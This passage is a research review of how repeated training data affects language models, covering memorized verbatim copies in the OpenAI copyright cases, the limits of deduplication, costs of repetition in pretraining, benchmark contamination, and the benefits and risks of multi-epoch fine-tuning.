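OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or 1.2 per million, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). PPC Land reports that the *Times*'s own expert found nearly the same rate, 1.1 per million, and that the longest passages had 29 and 43 words. In a parallel case over books, OpenAI says that at most 0.7 per million conversations contained text from the authors' works, typically a few dozen words (MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026)).

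OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that over a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation a week and the low rate of 1.2 per million held, ChatGPT would still output about 1,200 copies of the publishers' text every week.

The publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, arguing that the company had failed to preserve its logs (The New York Times, *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026*, 2026). They also accuse OpenAI of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's output for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced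 a filter against regurgitation. If most of the 20 million conversations came after that filter, the rate measured in them reflects the filter as well as the model.

The publishers' experts also tried to get models to reproduce the works, using models that were either not public or available only through a programming interface. With more than 250 million prompts, they got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works in the case, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those works.

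Both kinds of figures can be correct. The logs are better evidence of how often users receive copies than of what the weights contain, and the reverse is true of the deliberate attempts. Neither is simple to interpret, because ChatGPT can also quote from a web page it fetches, which looks the same to the reader but doesn't require memorization.

### What courts and scholars make of it

Courts disagree about whether a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine German songs, while the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion contained no copies of Getty Images' pictures. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a functional approach, in which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Under that approach, Llama 3.1 70B would probably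 contain Harry Potter but not *Sandman Slim*, and text that takes 10²¹ attempts to extract would not count. They consider this the likely outcome under current US law but an unsatisfying policy. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in related cases. Two US courts have held that training on copyrighted works can be fair use, which needs no permission from the owner, but American courts had not yet decided whether the model is a copy when Lemley and Cooper's article appeared. As of 2 November 2026, the publishers suing OpenAI were still waiting for a ruling, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

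### Copying by image generators

An image generator learns from captioned pictures. It has memorized a picture if, for example, the caption makes it generate a near-identical copy. Lemley and Cooper quote a former head of Stability AI, who said that Stable Diffusion squeezed 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, far too little to store most of them. But a model can use much more of its capacity for some images than for others.

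In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and others recovered about a hundred near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion by prompting it with the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images. Repeated images can therefore leak much as repeated text does. Because the search focused on the most duplicated images, it doesn't show how often ordinary prompts produce copies.

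### How much deduplication reduces leakage

The direct comparisons of models trained with and without duplicates are several years old, and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the web corpus C4 and generated 100,000 texts from each without a prompt. For the model trained on the original corpus, about 1.9% of the generated tokens belonged to a 50-token passage copied from the training data. Removing near-duplicate documents lowered this about tenfold, to about 0.19%, and removing repeated passages lowered it to about 0.14%.

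Kandpal and colleagues tested attacks that try to pick out memorized text by how confidently a model predicts it. On text that appeared only once in the training data, these attacks did little better than guessing. This fits the later Hubble experiment, in which a single copy barely lowered the loss. However, the result applies only to the attacks they tested, and a better one might succeed. An attack with low average accuracy can also still identify a few records with confidence.

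Carlini and colleagues compared a model trained on the original C4 with one trained on a deduplicated version. Among passages with up to about 35 copies in the original, deduplication reduced the share memorized from 3.6% to 1.2%. But the model trained on deduplicated data still memorized many of the passages that had hundreds of copies in the original. The team suspected that the filter had missed some of these copies, since no practical method finds every duplicate in hundreds of gigabytes of text.

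Even a small failure rate could explain this. A filter that removed 99% of the 61,036 copies of the wedding passage would leave about 610, far more than a model needs to memorize it.

Newer studies measure leakage much more precisely, but they don't isolate the effect of deduplication. Cooper and colleagues studied OLMo 2 and Llama models, which have no counterparts that differ only in whether the training data contained duplicates. The tenfold reduction is therefore the best available estimate for exact copies, but it may not hold for a model a hundred times larger.

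The reduction could also be smaller for near-copies. Lee and colleagues counted only exact matches, and filters leave many altered versions of a text in the training data. A model trained on several slightly different versions may output another, which an exact search would miss. Repeating the comparison and counting near-verbatim matches would show how much of the benefit remains.

### What deduplication can't prevent

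Deduplication does not protect a secret that appears only once, because there is no duplicate to remove. The risk to each such secret is low, but a web corpus contains many of them. If a corpus held 50 million phone numbers and an attacker could extract one in a million, the attacker would still obtain 50 people's numbers.

A secret can also appear often without any page being a duplicate. Suppose a person's phone number is on 200 different pages, such as forum posts, directories and old advertisements. A program that compares whole documents keeps all 200 because the pages are otherwise unrelated. A program that looks for repeated 50-token passages also misses the number, because it is only a few tokens long and the surrounding text differs each time. The model still trains on the number 200 times, often next to the person's name. To remove it, the developer has to search for personal data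 directly.

Similarly, a developer can delete every copy of a famous book, but reviews, fan sites and study guides will still quote it. In their study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues used the model Phi 4 as a control because it had not trained on whole copyrighted books. When they tested it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, they could extract text in only four small areas, all of which contained widely repeated quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The model had almost certainly memorized these from other sources.

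Extracting a quotation from a model doesn't prove that its developer trained on the book where the tester found it, because other pages may also contain the quotation. Long passages of ordinary prose from the middle of a novel are better evidence, since they are less likely to appear elsewhere.

Deduplication can itself create a small leak. The Council of Europe's draft report warns of security side channels, according to PPC Land. Whether a filter keeps a document can depend on whether the corpus contains a similar one, so an observer who learns which document the filter removed may learn something about the other.

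Deduplication reduces average memorization by reducing how many times the model sees repeated text, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on how much the model retains of an individual text from the exposures that remain. A formal limit requires a change to the training procedure, such as differential privacy, which restricts how much any one record can influence the model.

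## What repetition costs in pretraining

Repeated text also affects how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Each extra copy takes up training that could have gone to new text, so repetition usually makes these predictions somewhat worse. In some experiments, a small share of repeated text did far more damage than the lost training could explain. In others, four passes through the entire corpus did little harm. The experiments differ mainly in how much distinct text was repeated and how often.

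### Early evidence of a harmful middle range

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens were new and 10% came from a small pool of repeated text, so a smaller pool meant more copies of each text. A few copies or a very large number did little damage, but numbers in between made the models much worse. With about 100 copies, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text about as well as a model half its size trained without repeated text.

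The team suggested an explanation based on rough numbers. An 800-million-parameter model typically has a loss of about 2.0, and a model half its size about 2.2. Suppose the larger model could memorize the whole pool, but only by using up so much capacity that it handled all other text like the smaller one. Its average training loss would be

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training would favor the exchange even though it makes the model worse on new text. The model can't memorize a very large pool, and memorizing a tiny one takes up little capacity. Only a pool of intermediate size is small enough to memorize and large enough to take up a lot of capacity.

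Repetition most damaged the models' ability to copy from context. The team tested this by giving models the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel 11 times in a row, which should make the later copies easy to predict. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, at the worst repeat count, some models did as badly on this test as normal models a third their size. On ordinary text, their effective size fell by at most 15%. In one very small model, the probability of completing "Pot" as "Potters" after the name had appeared dropped from over 97% to under 4%.

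Models copy from context partly with induction heads, pairs of components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever token followed it then will follow again. Induction heads also deteriorated in several of the models, though Hernandez and colleagues considered this evidence less conclusive than the copying results.

### Changing only the number of copies

Every model in that study trained on 100 billion tokens, so the smaller ones saw far more tokens per parameter than the larger ones. This makes it hard to say how much computation the repeats wasted. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Jessica Chudnovsky, Joshua Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment but matched training length to model size. They trained six models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on deduplicated educational web pages. Their standard training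 length was 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of computation.

Repeated documents always supplied 10% of the tokens, and the team varied only how many copies of each there were. For the largest model, the numbers were as follows:

- Total training: 20 × 344 million = 6.9 billion tokens
- Training on repeated documents: 10% of that, or 0.69 billion tokens
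- Pool of distinct repeated text at the worst point: 0.69 billion / 155, or about 4.5 million tokens

With 10 copies instead of 155, the pool would have been 69 million tokens. The team shuffled the copies among the other documents and measured the loss on about 150 million tokens of held-out text.

For every model size, this loss was highest at an intermediate number of copies. Across all the training lengths tested, the worst setting raised it by 1.0% to 4.2% over a model trained without repeats. With more copies, the loss fell, but in some cases only slightly.

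### What a small rise in loss costs in compute

An increase of a few percent sounds minor, but lowering the loss by a few percent can take a lot of computation. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore asked how little compute a run without repeats would need to reach the same loss. They trained one model of each size without repeats and fitted the curve

L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. If a run with repeats used C operations and a run without them would need only C* to reach the same loss, then

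compute-equivalent loss = 1 − C*/C

The 344-million-parameter model used about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, for which the curve gives a loss of 2.93. For two thirds of that compute, it gives 3.01, only 2.6% higher. At the worst repeat count, the model's loss was about 3.01, so repetition had about the same effect as losing a third of the compute (a compute-equivalent loss of about 0.33).

The two percentages are so different because of the curve's shape. No amount of training can bring the loss below 2.365, so only about 0.56 of the model's loss was still reducible. The increase of 0.08 is about 14% of that, and because the curve is shallow, making up for it takes 50% more compute.

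If the repeats had merely been useless, the model would have performed about as well as one trained on 90% of the tokens, a compute-equivalent loss of about 0.1. The measured value is three times as high, so training on the repeats must have made the model worse at predicting other text.

The worst-case figure rose with model size, from 0.19 at 34 million parameters to 0.26 at 153 million and 0.33 at 344 million. These values are less certain than the existence of the peak, because the team fitted three constants to only six runs and trained one model per setting.

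### Predicting the worst repeat count

The worst repeat count fell as models grew. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted it with

R = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96)

where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large is therefore most vulnerable to about a ninth as many copies, of a much larger pool. The smallest model did worst with about 1,400 copies of 50,000 tokens. Training for a quarter or four times the standard length barely moved the peak.

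This law can't hold for very large models. At about 62 billion parameters, it puts the worst repeat count at one, which means no repetition. The team acknowledges this and doesn't treat the law as an exact forecast, but as a sign that the capacity to memorize grows faster than compute. Even that claim slightly overstates their results, because the most harmful pool grew in proportion to C^0.93, a little slower than compute. But the pool grew much faster than the number of training tokens, which rises with the square root of compute when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed.

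The exponent also depends on whether the parameter count includes embeddings, the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. Embeddings make up about 86% of the smallest model but only half of the largest. Leaving them out changes the exponent from −0.96 to roughly −0.62, based on those two models. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the published law gives about 7 copies and the version without embeddings gives about 14. Developers often repeat their best text about that many times, so it would be useful to know which figure is right, but the largest model tested is less than a twentieth of that size.

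### Why a middle-sized pool does the most harm

To find out whether the peak is peculiar to language models, the team looked for it in linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. In their version, the correct answer depends on many features, but the learner sees only m of them. The effect of the hidden features looks like random noise to the learner. The training set contains some unique examples and a pool of d others, each with r copies. The expected error on new examples is

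error = h × (1 + tr[(U + rD)⁻¹ (U + r²D) (U + rD)⁻¹])

Here h is the error that the hidden features cause even with the best possible weights. U and D are matrices that summarize the visible features of the unique and repeated examples, respectively, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The r² term distinguishes copies from new data. Including r copies of an example multiplies its influence by r. Every copy contains the same noise, so the variance of the total noise grows with r². With r different examples, the noise would partly cancel and its variance would grow only with r. When there are only a few copies, the two cases are still similar and the error hardly changes.

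When there are very many copies, the learner fits the repeated examples exactly, including their noise. A tiny pool of repeated examples can distort the weights in only a few directions, and the unique examples still determine the rest. With 100 visible features, plenty of unique examples and a practically unlimited number of copies, the formula implies that a pool of 5 examples raises the error by about 5%, while a pool of 80 makes it about five times as high. The larger pool affects most of the weights but has too few distinct examples for their noise to average out. In a much larger pool, the noise would average out.

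In simulations of linear regression, the worst pool size grew with the number of visible features, much as it grew with the size of the language models. The peak may therefore be a general statistical effect. But linear regression leaves out most of what happens inside a language model, so the simulations don't prove that the same mechanism causes the peak in both.

### Repeating the whole corpus

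Repeating an entire corpus a few times does much less harm. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out what developers should do when they run out of new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

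The team estimated how much new text a repeated corpus is worth. For U unique tokens and R passes after the first, their formula is

effective tokens = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

Four passes over the corpus are then worth about as much as 3.7 times as much unique data, and 16 passes about 10.5 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times. The common advice that four epochs are almost as good as four times as much unique data comes from these results.

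A 0.5% increase in loss may still matter. On the curve that Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted, the same relative increase would be equivalent to training their largest model with about 8% less compute. That curve comes from different models and data, so the figure is only a rough guide.

### Is four epochs still the right number?

Newer studies show that the number of useful passes over a dataset depends on the model, the data and the training settings. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved for a form of linear regression that each early pass is worth nearly as much as new data, and that the number of useful passes grows with the size of the dataset. Their language-model experiments showed the same trend.

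Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens directly. They found how much new text would give the same loss as the repeated run, subtracted the tokens seen in the first pass, and divided the result by the number of repeated tokens. For example, if four passes through 1 billion tokens do as well as one pass through 3.4 billion, the 3 billion repeated tokens have added as much as 2.4 billion new ones, so each is worth 0.8 of a new token.

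On web text, tokens in a second pass were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of new ones. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to one half at about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and N the number of parameters. This comes to about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300. At a value of one half, five passes are worth three times the original corpus, while the 2023 formula gives 4.5 times. Repeats may therefore lose value sooner than the older formula implies. Four passes can still have little effect on the loss, because the loss falls slowly as a model sees more text.

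The same study explains why researchers have disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. When every model had the same 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When the amount of unique text grew with the model, the best number stayed near 4 on web text. Larger models therefore need fewer passes only if the amount of unique text stays the same.

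Chai and Xiong found that repeats keep their value better when a model has more training tokens per parameter, but *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) implies the opposite. Chai and Xiong suspect that the other result comes from inferring the value from a fitted formula, which can turn small errors in the loss into large errors in the value.

Training settings matter as well. The 2023 formula can't describe a model that gets worse with more passes, since it never gives repeated text a negative value. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead add a penalty to the loss. In its simplest form, this is

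P × R × N/U

where P is a constant that they fit to the experiments. The penalty grows with every extra pass and is larger for a big model with little unique text. Increasing weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training, from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%. It made models slightly worse when nothing repeated, so it is worthwhile only when data is scarce.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues had found much the same in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), with only 200 million tokens of text. Too many passes raised the loss under standard settings, but with weight decay up to about 30 times the usual value, the best models were trained for 8 or 16 passes. Chudnovsky and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.01, so a developer who uses stronger weight decay might see less damage. Nobody has yet tested this for a small pool with many copies.

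The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text and the order of the copies. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeated mathematical text could largely replace new mathematical text, while Wikipedia lost much of its value after more than two passes. Chai and Xiong found that code tolerated less repetition than prose. Training on each part of the corpus several times in a row was also far worse than going through the whole corpus before repeating any part.

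### When repeating good text is the better option

Most of these experiments compare repeated text with new text of the same quality, but a developer who has used up the best text may have to choose between repeating it and adding worse text. Fang and colleagues compared ten passes through a heavily filtered web corpus with one pass through the collection it came from, which was ten times as large. With increased weight decay, the repeated corpus gave better benchmark results.

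Developers now use repetition in a more targeted way. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that varying repetition by quality, with the best documents repeated most, worked better than selecting the top documents and repeating them all equally. *K2-V2* based the repeat count on how many copies of a document had been found on the web. A document with 2 to 5 copies got a weight of 3, and one with more than 1,000 got a weight of 10. Its developers chose these weights by judgement, with the help of small experiments.

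*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) explains how small experiments can mislead developers about repeated data. Suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens of excellent text and wants it to make up 10% of training. In a trial run of 10 billion tokens, the model sees this text once, but in a full run of 1 trillion tokens, it sees it 100 times. The trial would show the benefit of the text without the harm from repeating it. A better trial uses a sample of the text small enough that the model sees it 100 times, as in the full run.

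### When the repeated text is the test

All of these harms were measured on text that was not in the training data. If the training data includes the test, repetition makes a model look better. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied this with MATH, a benchmark whose test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained models with up to 344 million parameters on web text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set.

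Models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test scored about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply. The gain disappeared when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, so the models had memorized solutions instead of learning to solve problems. But models this small can hardly solve any MATH problems, so the experiment can't show whether a more capable model would learn something general from the same copies.

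The loss on the test set changed with far fewer copies than the score did. According to the team's fitted curves, training on a single copy lowered the loss below what unlimited training on the clean corpus could achieve. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models memorized the problems, because one copy contains 1.4 million tokens of competition mathematics, from which a model trained on web pages can also learn the notation and the usual form of a solution.

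Further training on new text weakened the effect of the copies, as in the Hubble experiments on memorization. Random sampling weakened it too, because one wrong token can lead the model away from the memorized solution. For heavily contaminated models, switching from always choosing the most probable token to ordinary sampling cut the score by a factor of up to 40.

Larger models can gain from far fewer copies, especially late in training. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 53.3% after fine-tuning on about 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies each of six benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after training on 15,000 ordinary examples.

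Training on some of a benchmark's test questions can also raise scores on the rest, so keeping some questions out of training doesn't always expose the problem. Spiesberger and colleagues found that these gains did not extend to related benchmarks. A developer who checks only the unused questions could therefore mistake familiarity with one benchmark for a broader improvement in reasoning.

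## When repeating a small fine-tuning set helps

Developers often go through a fine-tuning set several times. The Olmo 3 team made two passes through more than 2 million examples. s1 and LIMO, two recipes for teaching a model to reason from a thousand examples or fewer, use 5 and 15 passes respectively. Good reasoning examples are expensive to produce, but repetition can help even when more are available. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared repetition directly with training on new examples and found that repetition gave much better results.

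### Fewer examples, more passes

The team fine-tuned three base models on long worked examples written by other models. The examples covered mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions, and were up to 10,000 tokens long. Each update used one example, so a budget of 51,200 updates allowed one pass through 51,200 examples, 32 passes through 1,600, or anything in between.

The table gives average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The last column gives the share of tokens in the training examples for which the model's top prediction was correct, as a range over the three models.

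| Passes | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7–76.6% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 84.1–88.5% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 91.6–96.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 97.7–99.9% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100% |

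Olmo3-7B was more than twice as accurate after 32 passes through 1,600 examples as after a single pass through 51,200. For each model, Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for the single pass, so the tuning did not favor repetition.

Olmo3-7B stopped improving at about the point where it had memorized the training set, and the team suggests using memorization as a signal to stop training. That signal would have come too late for the Qwen models. Qwen3-4B did best after 8 passes and had lost more than half of its accuracy by 128 passes, and Qwen3-8B declined as well. The extra passes may not be the only cause, because the runs with more passes also used fewer distinct examples.

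More distinct examples still help if the number of passes stays the same. In a separate experiment, Olmo3-7B learned from math solutions written by a stronger model. After sixteen passes, it scored 26.1% when trained on 400 solutions and 35.5% when trained on 1,600.

The best models were badly overfitted by the usual measure. Their loss on 1,000 held-out examples rose substantially with more passes, even as they solved more problems. This is possible because the loss measures how well a model predicts the wording of somebody else's solution, and a model can reach the right answer with a different solution. Models also lost less general knowledge from many passes through 200 examples than from the same number of updates on new ones, as measured by MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects.

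### How much comes from finishing the answer

Much of the gain came from finishing more responses. After one pass, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its responses. The rest ran to the 30,000-token limit, usually without giving an answer that could be scored. After 32 passes, it finished 89%.

Kopiczko and colleagues give a detailed breakdown for GPQA, where the model answered 198 questions four times each:

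| Passes | Finished answers, out of 792 | Correct answers | Share of finished answers that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 244 | 105 | 43.0% |
| 4 | 488 | 223 | 45.7% |
| 16 | 781 | 317 | 40.6% |

Accuracy among finished answers did not rise, so the improvement on this test came almost entirely from finishing more often. Because GPQA questions have four options, random guessing on the 537 additional finished answers would have produced about 134 correct ones, nearly two thirds of the actual increase of 212.

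But this doesn't show that the model's reasoning stayed the same. The model trained for one pass probably finished mostly the easier questions, in which case scoring about 41% on nearly all the questions is an improvement. AIME would be a better test because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which are hard to guess, but the paper has no such breakdown for AIME.

It is also unclear why a model needs repetition to learn to stop. Every training example has an ending, so both models saw 51,200 endings, but the model that learned to stop saw only 1,600 different ones.

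*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model whose accuracy rose until the fifth or sixth pass, suggests that exposure bias is one reason some overfitting helps. During training, a model always continues correct text, but in use it continues its own output, including any mistakes. Over thousands of tokens, small deviations can add up until the text no longer resembles anything in the training data. A model that assigns very high probability to each next token may deviate less often. This would explain why long answers benefit so much, but neither team tested it.

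Another result suggests that the model learns a way of working from the examples more than it learns mathematics. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B only on solutions with wrong final answers, and it did about as well as when trained on correct ones. After 16 passes, it scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 with the wrong solutions and 37.3% with the correct ones. The wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, which could have made up for their errors.

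### Do other experiments agree?

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the same advantage in a larger model, Qwen3-14B, with 32 examples per update instead of one. Eight passes through about 2,500 mathematical examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 48.0% for one pass through 20,000. Repetition also gave better results on coding and science tests. Eight passes through all 20,000 examples did better still, at 66.0%, but took eight times as much computation.

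Early in training, the answers became much longer and often less accurate, with the model going through one unproductive approach after another. Later they became shorter and better. A short training run can therefore stop while the answers are still long and unproductive, which fits the low completion rate after one pass.

Overfitting did appear when Kopiczko and colleagues trained more aggressively. With 16 passes and a learning rate that fell over time, most scores held steady or improved. When they doubled the learning rate and kept it constant, accuracy fell on most tests, including mathematics. They also used a 50% higher learning rate for Qwen3-4B than for the other two models, which may have contributed to its early decline.

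Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, measured the effect of repetition by validation loss instead of by solved problems. They pretrained 150-million-parameter models on web text and then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. In all three areas, the models could make up to 64 passes over the data before overfitting. When the same data came at the end of pretraining, as in midtraining, the limit was 32 passes. Stronger weight decay, which makes repetition less harmful in pretraining, had little effect in the midtraining runs.

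The figure of 64 comes from very small models and only a few repeat counts, so it is not a general limit for fine-tuning. The paper's main finding is that mixing ordinary web text into fine-tuning, which the authors call replay, also improved results on the new material. At best, replay was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much of the new material.

### Gains that later training can undo

A fine-tuned model often goes through further training, and extra passes through the fine-tuning set can make that training less effective. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found that two passes through half the examples usually beat one pass through all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. Eight passes gave a better model than two before reinforcement learning, but a worse one afterward.

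One likely reason is that heavy repetition makes a model's answers less varied. Reinforcement learning rewards the better of a model's own attempts, so the model learns little if those attempts are all alike. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, compared 2 passes with 32 in a 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose only from 15.2% to 15.8%. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell from 0.184 to 0.024, and the model then gained less from reinforcement learning. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) proposes measuring entropy before reinforcement learning to identify models that would gain less from it.

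Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, found a cost that was invisible at the end of fine-tuning. He trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own correct solutions to mathematical problems, in three ways:

- 4,480 solutions to different problems, once each
- 579 solutions to different problems, about eight times each
- the same 579 problems about eight times each, with a new solution every time

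All three models solved about 95% of the test problems. Sheikh then trained them for one pass on 8,544 everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. The model trained on repeated solutions fell from 95.4% to 86.0%, while the other two stayed at about 95%. The third model had seen the same few problems just as often, so the drop came from repeating the text of the solutions.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In a harsher version of the later training, the extra loss ranged from about 13 to 61 percentage points, depending on the run and the set of problems. The effect also depended on the training method. Sheikh had trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, while leaving the original weights fixed. When he merged the adapter into the model and started a new one, the instruction training no longer harmed the model with repeated solutions, but the harsher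 version still did. Even the harsher version did not erase the ability, since five updates of reasoning training afterward restored nearly all of it.

### Why pretraining gives a different answer

In pretraining, repeating a small pool of text a moderate number of times can harm a model considerably. This need not conflict with the fine-tuning results, because the pretraining studies mostly measured loss on new text. Repetition also raised that loss in the models of Kopiczko and colleagues. It improved only their task accuracy, and pretraining studies rarely measure whether a model finishes a long answer.

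Fine-tuning also has a different purpose from pretraining, which teaches a model most of what it will know. By the time a base model is fine-tuned, it has already trained on a lot of mathematics, and it may mainly need to learn to work step by step, check its results and stop when finished. A few hundred examples can demonstrate these habits.

Ren and colleagues found support for this by training Qwen3-14B on solutions to a simple number game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, although the game contains almost no competition mathematics. Training on real mathematical examples raised accuracy to 66.0%, so the content of the examples still mattered.

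If this explanation is right, repetition should do worse when the skill is new. Sheikh tested this by training a model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, which the original model did correctly only 0.2% of the time. Training on many worked solutions once each raised accuracy to 66.3%, while repeating a smaller set raised it to only 37.9%. This is one artificial task, but it is the most direct evidence that repetition's advantage depends on what the model can already do.

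### The privacy cost

A model that predicts every token of its training examples correctly would pass the 50-token test on all of them. Kopiczko and colleagues didn't run that test, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If a model predicts a share a of the tokens correctly and its errors are independent, it continues a passage perfectly for 50 tokens with probability

a⁵⁰

For Olmo3-7B, this is about 2% after 8 passes (a = 0.922), 36% after 16 (a = 0.98) and nearly 100% after 32. Errors tend to cluster at the hard words, so the real figures for 8 and 16 passes are probably higher. Test accuracy rose only from 36.5% to 38.8% over the same range. Most of the verbatim memorization therefore came after the model had nearly reached its final accuracy, so a developer with sensitive data could stop early and lose little accuracy.

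This hardly matters for machine-written solutions to mathematical problems, but it would matter a lot for a few hundred patient letters or customer complaints. The team trained the models to predict only the responses and not the prompts, which is common practice and gives the users' own words some protection. But the model still learns a name or an account number from the prompt if the response repeats it.

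### Repeating a fact or rewording it

Fine-tuning on a few fixed texts can teach a skill, but it often fails to teach facts. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with six sentences giving details such as birth date and employer. They trained some models on a single version of each biography and others on several versions that differed in wording or sentence order. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of the people and tested them on questions about the rest.

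*Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023) reports an accuracy of 9.7% after training on a single version and 96.6% after training on five wordings with shuffled sentences. If a birth date always follows the same words in training, the model may learn to produce it only after those words. When the researchers mixed questions into the original training instead of adding them afterwards, accuracy exceeded 85% even with a single version, so varied wording is not the only way to make a fact usable.

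Newer experiments with natural text and larger models show a smaller and less consistent advantage for paraphrasing. According to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), repeating the original text helped up to about 20 exposures, after which performance fell sharply. With nine paraphrases, performance kept improving until about 40 exposures. This held only for models with at least 7 billion parameters, and paraphrasing slightly harmed a model with 1 billion. The advantage also nearly vanished when each update included more unrelated text, probably because that text also prevents overfitting.

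*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on repeated statements of a fact with training on a mixture of restatements, questions and implications, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. After repetition, the models often gave roughly right but inexact answers, and counting these as correct raised their accuracy by 26 to 28 percentage points. Models trained on the mixture gave exact answers more often, though some of their training examples were more like the test questions.

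Shilov and colleagues' paraphrase experiments showed that rewording also makes a model less likely to recite the source. This does not protect private facts. A model trained on five letters that each word someone's diagnosis differently may be unable to recite any of the letters, yet more likely to give the diagnosis to anyone who asks.

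## Whether repetition changes a model's behaviour and values

A model trained many times on the same opinion piece may be able to recite it. It is much less clear whether it also becomes more likely to express that opinion when a user asks about the subject. Very few experiments have tested this directly. Most of the evidence comes from studies that varied something else, such as the content of the training text or the length of fine-tuning.

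### The weighting argument

k copies of a text carry k times the weight of one copy in the average gradient. If the text expresses a stance or shows a behaviour, the copies should also push the model towards it more strongly than one copy would. Deduplication would then change the mix of views a model learns from, as well as what it can reproduce verbatim.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 documents in a corpus are copies of one opinion piece in favor of a new tax. Deduplication leaves one copy among 901 documents, which reduces the piece's share of the corpus from 10% to about 0.1%. Now suppose that 50 of the other documents, all by different authors, oppose the tax. The model would train on 100 documents for the tax and 50 against it before deduplication, but on one for it and 50 against it afterwards.

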